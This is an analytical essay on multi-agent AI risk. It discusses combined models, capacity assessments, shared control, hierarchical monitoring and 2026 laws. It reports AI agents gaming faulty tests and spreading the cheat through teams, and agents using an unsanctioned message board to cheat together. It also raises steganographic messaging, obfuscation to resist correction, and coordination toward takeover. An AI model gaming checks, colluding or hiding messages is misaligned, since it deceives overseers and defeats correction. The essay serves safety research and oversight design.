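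Combining models can also make it less effective to keep one private. The system in the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) passes tasks to models from several developers. It outperformed the publicly accessible frontier models and roughly matched Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on a range of engineering, science and reasoning tests. It used neither of those two models because they were not publicly accessible. If a developer withholds a model for safety reasons, others may therefore gain access to the model's abilities sooner than the developer expects.

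Most combinations of models are less impressive. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six ways of merging the weights of varied fine-tuned models. Only one method consistently produced a model that beat all the models merged into it. The study covered only fairly small models.

The gain from choosing among models' answers is also limited. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a perfect selector, which always picked the right model, would cut errors by 54% compared with using a single model. But no selector can find a right answer that no model gave. If the best model answers 90% of questions correctly and all the models fail on the same 6%, choosing among them can't achieve more than 94%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, which covers 67 models, reports that the strongest increasingly fail on the same questions. These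 shared failures limit systems that select or vote, but they don't rule out a contribution like Group B's, which was an ability A's system lacked.

These gains were all measured on tests, and none is evidence that a combined system could resist being switched off. But they do show that a team can't safely judge a model's future abilities from its performance on release day. One developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) prepares its models for testing with "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" in mind. That is sensible, but it can't cover tools published later. Government testers face a similar problem. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its tests understate what models can do because they use a simple scaffold and cap the text a model may process.

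### Behavior that spreads between agents

Combining AI systems can change how they behave as well as what they can do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that just returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

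When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating also rose among agents working alone when Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, with 30 out of 68 cheating.

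An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents prevented more cheating than these rejections did, but mainly when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82% copied one marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the code of six neighbors. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but where they posted warnings, it was 12% after three rounds. Over all 12 networks, the cheating rate was 44% among agents that had a cheater as a neighbor and only 2% among the rest. When the networks moved on to a new problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

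These results are evidence about whether safety training still works when systems are combined. A developer that tested this model only on its own would have seen a fairly low rate of cheating and might have missed the much higher rate in teams. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Good behavior in a single system can therefore carry over to a group, so Critch's two problems may overlap more than the argument about incentives suggests. Relying on one company's models for this would be unwise, since in another experiment Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

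Something similar happened outside a designed experiment in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, according to an investigation by the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research. The investigation is summarized in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). It isn't clear how much the agents corrupted one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

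Neither case is an example of Type 1a, even on a small scale, because one developer would probably be primarily responsible for what such a group of agents became. OpenAI developed and ran all the agents on the message board, and every agent in Vaid's networks was a copy of the same OpenAI model.

Agents from different companies might be less likely to adopt the same cheat, and a few that refused to copy it could slow its spread. But no single company would have all the records or be able to stop all the agents, so people might take longer to notice a problem and end it.

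## What research and oversight could reduce the risk?

Critch and Krueger propose assessing what public algorithms and hardware could become in combination. They suggest this as a remedy for AI pollution, and it is also their most direct remedy for Type 1a. The assessments would have to be accurate, and they would achieve nothing unless teams gave up profitable releases because of them.

### Judging what the parts could become

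Such an assessment shouldn't require knowing how to build the system. If it did, the assessors would either be guessing or hold some of the most dangerous knowledge in the world. But recognizing that a necessary component is missing takes less knowledge than building the whole system. An inspector who finds that a country has no enriched uranium or plutonium can be confident that it isn't about to build a nuclear bomb, even if the inspector couldn't design one.

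Direction 26 in ARCHES, "capacity oversight criteria", aims to identify which capacities a research group would need to build a prepotent AI, much as a nuclear weapons program needs uranium, and which capacities would be enough. Regulators could use these criteria to decide which groups must register and submit to outside audits. American farms are already subject to similar rules, some of which apply only above a certain level of production, land area or fuel storage.

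Critch and Krueger would start with games, because building prepotent systems to find the threshold for prepotence would create the risk the research is meant to reduce. Researchers could measure how much processing speed and memory an algorithm needs to beat humans or other algorithms, and when a fast learner gains a lasting advantage over a slower one. The eventual goal is a theory for predicting which of two systems would dominate without having them compete. Researchers could then use it to estimate what resources an AI would need to dominate humanity.

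The real world is very different from games, though, and a program that wins at one game may be useless at everything else. Algorithms also improve, so a limit on computing power that is safe this year may be too high in three years. And nobody could safely test the finished theory against a real case of prepotence. At best, regulators might learn from this research that some groups are clearly far from developing prepotent AI, which would still be useful.

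The research could also do harm, as Critch and Krueger admit. Experiments on how one system comes to dominate another might select for AI with a general tendency to dominate. If researchers published the capacities that prepotence requires, malicious people would learn what to acquire. Developers might also keep their computing power just below the level that would trigger an audit, much as many drivers travel at almost exactly the speed limit. Regulators should therefore set the limits assuming that many groups will stop just short of them.

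For Type 1a, this last problem is worse than it looks, because the criteria apply to one group at a time. Suppose a group needs outside oversight once it has 100 units of computing power, and ten groups each stop at 90. None of them would need oversight, although together they have 900 units. Assessors could look at the total instead, but they couldn't test every combination of algorithms. A thousand public algorithms can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. They would need a theory of which abilities complement one another, and Direction 26 includes no plan for developing one.

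In their discussion of formal verification (Direction 3), Critch and Krueger warn that developers who know every safety test may learn to pass the tests without making their systems safe. They recommend always withholding some tests when the stakes are very high. But a company is less likely to respect a verdict if it can't see how the assessors reached it, so assessors may have to give up some trust to prevent developers from gaming the tests.

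*Distributional AGI Safety* instead suggests watching the agents already in use for three signs that a network of them is becoming generally intelligent. The hardest tasks that the network's best teams can complete get harder, new collaborations produce new abilities more often, and some agents settle into stable groups that exchange a lot of information. There may be no clear moment when the network becomes generally intelligent, so monitors would have to follow trends as well as thresholds.

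Monitoring requires much less foresight than assessing everything in public circulation. It would work best for gradual changes, such as the growth of a machine economy. If A's system became prepotent within hours of finding B's algorithm, the monitors might notice too late to intervene. They would also need data from many competing companies.

### Sharing control

Even a perfect assessment would be useless if the teams ignored it. Critch and Krueger set four objectives for AI that affects several stakeholders, which could make cooperation easier:

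- Collaborative governance means that companies, governments and other groups exchange reliable information and commitments about powerful AI.
- Avoiding races by sharing control means making joint oversight of AI systems so easy and attractive that teams feel less pressure to deploy first.
- Reducing idiosyncratic risk-taking means giving several groups a say, so that no group can expose everyone to a danger that only it thinks worthwhile.
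- Existential safety systems are organizations of people, machines or both that exist mainly to protect humanity from catastrophe. They might watch for dangerous manufacturing capabilities, forecast new technologies, warn of conflicts or issue shutdown commands.

Collaborative governance supports the other three. Companies can't share control without exchanging information and commitments, and a safety system that monitors the whole world would be too easy to misuse if one country ran it. Fewer races would also reduce risk-taking, since competitors take risks to get ahead. A committee with experience weighing such risks would be better able to run a safety system.

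Reducing the pressure to race could lower Type 1a risk. If two teams can share control of one powerful system, each has less reason to rush out its own. They can then devote more resources to safety and are less likely to produce an MPAI between them. A simple example of shared control is a computer that runs only after several people have entered their passwords. Two institutes could also give each other some control over how they use a new technology.

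Rivals might agree to merge their projects. Critch and Krueger imagine two teams that each consider their own approach safer and more likely to succeed. A trusted mediator, possibly an AI system, helps them agree on which team would probably win a race. They then combine their work and give the likely winner slightly more influence.

This kind of agreement looks achievable under ideal conditions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved that two ideal reasoners with the same prior beliefs can bring their estimates to within $\varepsilon$ of each other by exchanging about $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits of information, which is only about 100 bits for a gap of 0.1. But rival companies don't start with the same beliefs, and each would gain by exaggerating its chances.

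Shared control would help known rivals more than A and B, who may never have thought of themselves as competitors. A merger would also change the type of risk, since a single team would have primary responsibility and any MPAI it built would fall under Types 1b to 1e. That would still be progress, because somebody would be responsible for the whole system.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle. Competition authorities are rightly suspicious when rival companies exchange information and make mutual commitments. An agreement to delay a product for safety reasons could look much like an agreement to keep prices high, and might serve both purposes. Critch and Krueger accept that sharing control may be hard to reconcile with antitrust law. They conclude that companies first need forms of collaborative governance that prevent collusion, but don't explain what these would be.

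Collaboration can also lead to groupthink in committees, and institutions that depend on one another can fail together. Critch and Krueger warn that involving more groups can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody deals with a danger everyone knows about. A badly designed committee could therefore recreate the problem behind Type 1a.

### Watching and securing groups of AI systems

Critch and Krueger explicitly identify six of their 29 research directions as ways to reduce Type 1a. None of the six is among the twelve directions about one person delegating to one AI system. Two of those twelve, on inferring what humans believe (Direction 7) and modeling how they think (Direction 8), might even increase every Tier 1 risk. An AI with a detailed model of human minds could absorb human knowledge on a huge scale or manipulate society.

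Direction 13, "rigorous coordination models", is the most theoretical of the six. In economists' standard theory of choice, a single rational agent maximizes expected value given its beliefs. Direction 13 would extend this theory to a group of AI systems with a shared goal. The extended theory would have to include the messages that members exchange and the norms that restrict each member for the group's benefit. Researchers might then be able to prove that a given group is unlikely to become prepotent.

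The connection to Type 1a is less direct. Critch and Krueger suggest that developers may not coordinate until such problems and solutions are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about them and knows that everyone else does too. That seems plausible, because a company is more likely to hold back if it expects its rivals to recognize the same danger. But the theory may not apply to systems that serve competing companies, because those systems don't have a shared goal.

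Direction 14 concerns the messages that AI systems send one another. Developers could train systems to use something close to human language and have a person occasionally check the messages and penalize unclear ones. The more people who can understand the messages, the easier it is for different developers to coordinate. However, training could reward messages that satisfy the human reader without informing them. Systems may also learn steganography, the hiding of information inside a message that looks innocent.

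Even when AI systems' messages are readable, someone still has to notice how the systems behave toward one another. Direction 15 is research on classifying the relationships between AI systems and detecting the dangerous ones. If two companies' products were moving toward conflict, for example, an alarm could alert the developers to recall them, or other AI systems could try to keep the peace. Critch and Krueger point out that failure would also be informative, because if the relationships proved too complicated to make safe, researchers could argue for building only one very powerful system, or none.

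Directions 16 and 17 would organize AI systems into a hierarchy like a large company's. Under Direction 16, some systems act as middle managers that check the systems below them and write reports for people. Without such reports, governments would have to choose between slowing the economy to keep humans involved and no longer knowing what the systems were doing collectively. Critch and Krueger fear that some governments would choose speed and then fail to recognize scattered development work that was dangerous in combination.

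A hierarchy lets a few people oversee many systems. If the person at the top and every manager each review ten others, four layers of managers are enough to cover 100,000 systems at the bottom. But errors compound at each layer. If each layer passes on 90% of serious warnings, only about 66% reach the top.

Direction 17 would reduce this problem by placing people at many levels of the hierarchy to answer queries from systems that are uncertain what to do. National or worldwide laws against uncoordinated development could then work partly by punishing individuals who neglected their duties, which would give someone a personal reason to care about the combined result. But companies may prefer to use fewer people, either to work faster or to avoid being accountable. Critch and Krueger also note that people may not report the risk of an unlikely disaster if they feel awkward raising it.

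The last of the six is Direction 28, "reimplementation security", which would make it harder to turn a released system into a dangerous one. A developer might scramble a program's code so that outsiders can run it but not easily understand or change it. Cloud companies might restrict access to the hardware that people need to reverse-engineer a powerful system.

Scrambling code defends better against careless modification than against the combination in the A and B story. A's system could benefit from B's algorithm without understanding it, as long as it could run it. Scrambled code would also be harder for independent assessors to examine. Worse, an AI that resisted correction could use the same techniques to stop people from repairing it.

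### When better coordination is the danger

Research on cooperation between AI systems may make the problem worse. Under Direction 13, Critch and Krueger warn of "runaway coordination schemes" that could cause a Type 1a event. A coalition would need to cooperate well to take power from humanity, and machines would need to do the same to run an economy without people. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated well when they used a message board to help one another cheat.

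ARCHES suggests developing methods of cooperation between machines in which a human could be one of the participants. This would keep the exchanges slow and simple enough for a person to follow. But companies might not want to use these methods, because machines that wait for human replies will probably lose business to faster ones.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) later scored research fields by how much they help to prevent such disasters, and called the scores "entirely subjective". Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI agents to interact, got 2 out of 10. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, and feared that machines might become so much better at cooperating that they gradually replaced people. Teaching AI systems what their users want got 1 out of 10, because it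 mostly helps companies release products sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties.

Critch gave his highest scores, 8 out of 10, to interpretability and to accountability, the ability to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI does. He gave 7 to computational social choice, the study of algorithms for group decisions. His main reason is that governments rarely require what looks technically impossible. Companies can dismiss a demand for a safety technique as unrealistic if it is ten years away, but this is harder once researchers have published a solution.

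This is a convincing reason to work on assessments before anyone requires them. The low score for preference learning is more debatable. If Krueger is right that commercial incentives won't solve single/single alignment in time, progress on it could both prevent some disasters and lead to earlier product releases.

### Tests and laws in 2026

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) criticize developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. The paper describes three ways a group of AI systems can go wrong. Systems with the same goal may fail to cooperate, systems with different goals may come into conflict, and systems that ought to compete may collude.

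Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely. The closest to Type 1a is "emergent agency", in which a combination of harmless systems develops new goals or abilities. They recommend testing groups of AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as manipulation and overriding safeguards, and then checking how well the results match real deployments.

A calculation by Critch shows why testing each product separately may not be enough. Suppose people will perform a million operations with AI, and any one of them could cause a disaster. To be just 55% sure that all of them will be safe, the average confidence in each must be

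$$0.55^{1/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 99.99994\%.$$

A few thousand successful test runs can't justify that much confidence. Regulators would need either a theory of why the operations are safe or some way to stop a failure from spreading.

Researchers have begun to test groups of agents, as Vaid did in the experiments on cheating. *Colosseum* (2026) concerns auditing cooperating agents for collusion. But *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) still identifies a gap between checking each agent and ensuring that the whole system is safe. It proposes monitoring for general intelligence that emerges from a network, along with a certification scheme that doesn't disadvantage companies that comply.

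*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of defense for a future economy of AI agents: market rules, safety checks on each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The agents would trade in an environment separated from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, and people would verify their outputs before these affected the outside world. This might have kept B's algorithm away from A's system. But one layer can make up for another's failure only if they tend to fail for different reasons, and strong commercial pressure could weaken all four at once.

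The law is further behind. Critch observes that a harm is easier to define and punish legally when someone in particular is responsible for it. California's SB 53 fits this pattern because it places duties on the developers of individual models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It covers catastrophic risks to which a developer's own model would "materially contribute", even if other people's software is also involved. Group A might therefore have duties under SB 53, but Group B would have none if it had only published an algorithm. New York's RAISE Act also regulates large developers individually.

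The EU AI Act does more to divide responsibility between companies. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its legal provider and takes on the provider's duties. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs. The Act exempts most people who publish free, open-source components from this requirement, so Group B would probably be exempt.

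Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A scaffold involves no training, so it wouldn't meet this test however much it added to the model's abilities. None of the three laws clearly makes anyone responsible for finding out what different developers' systems could become together.
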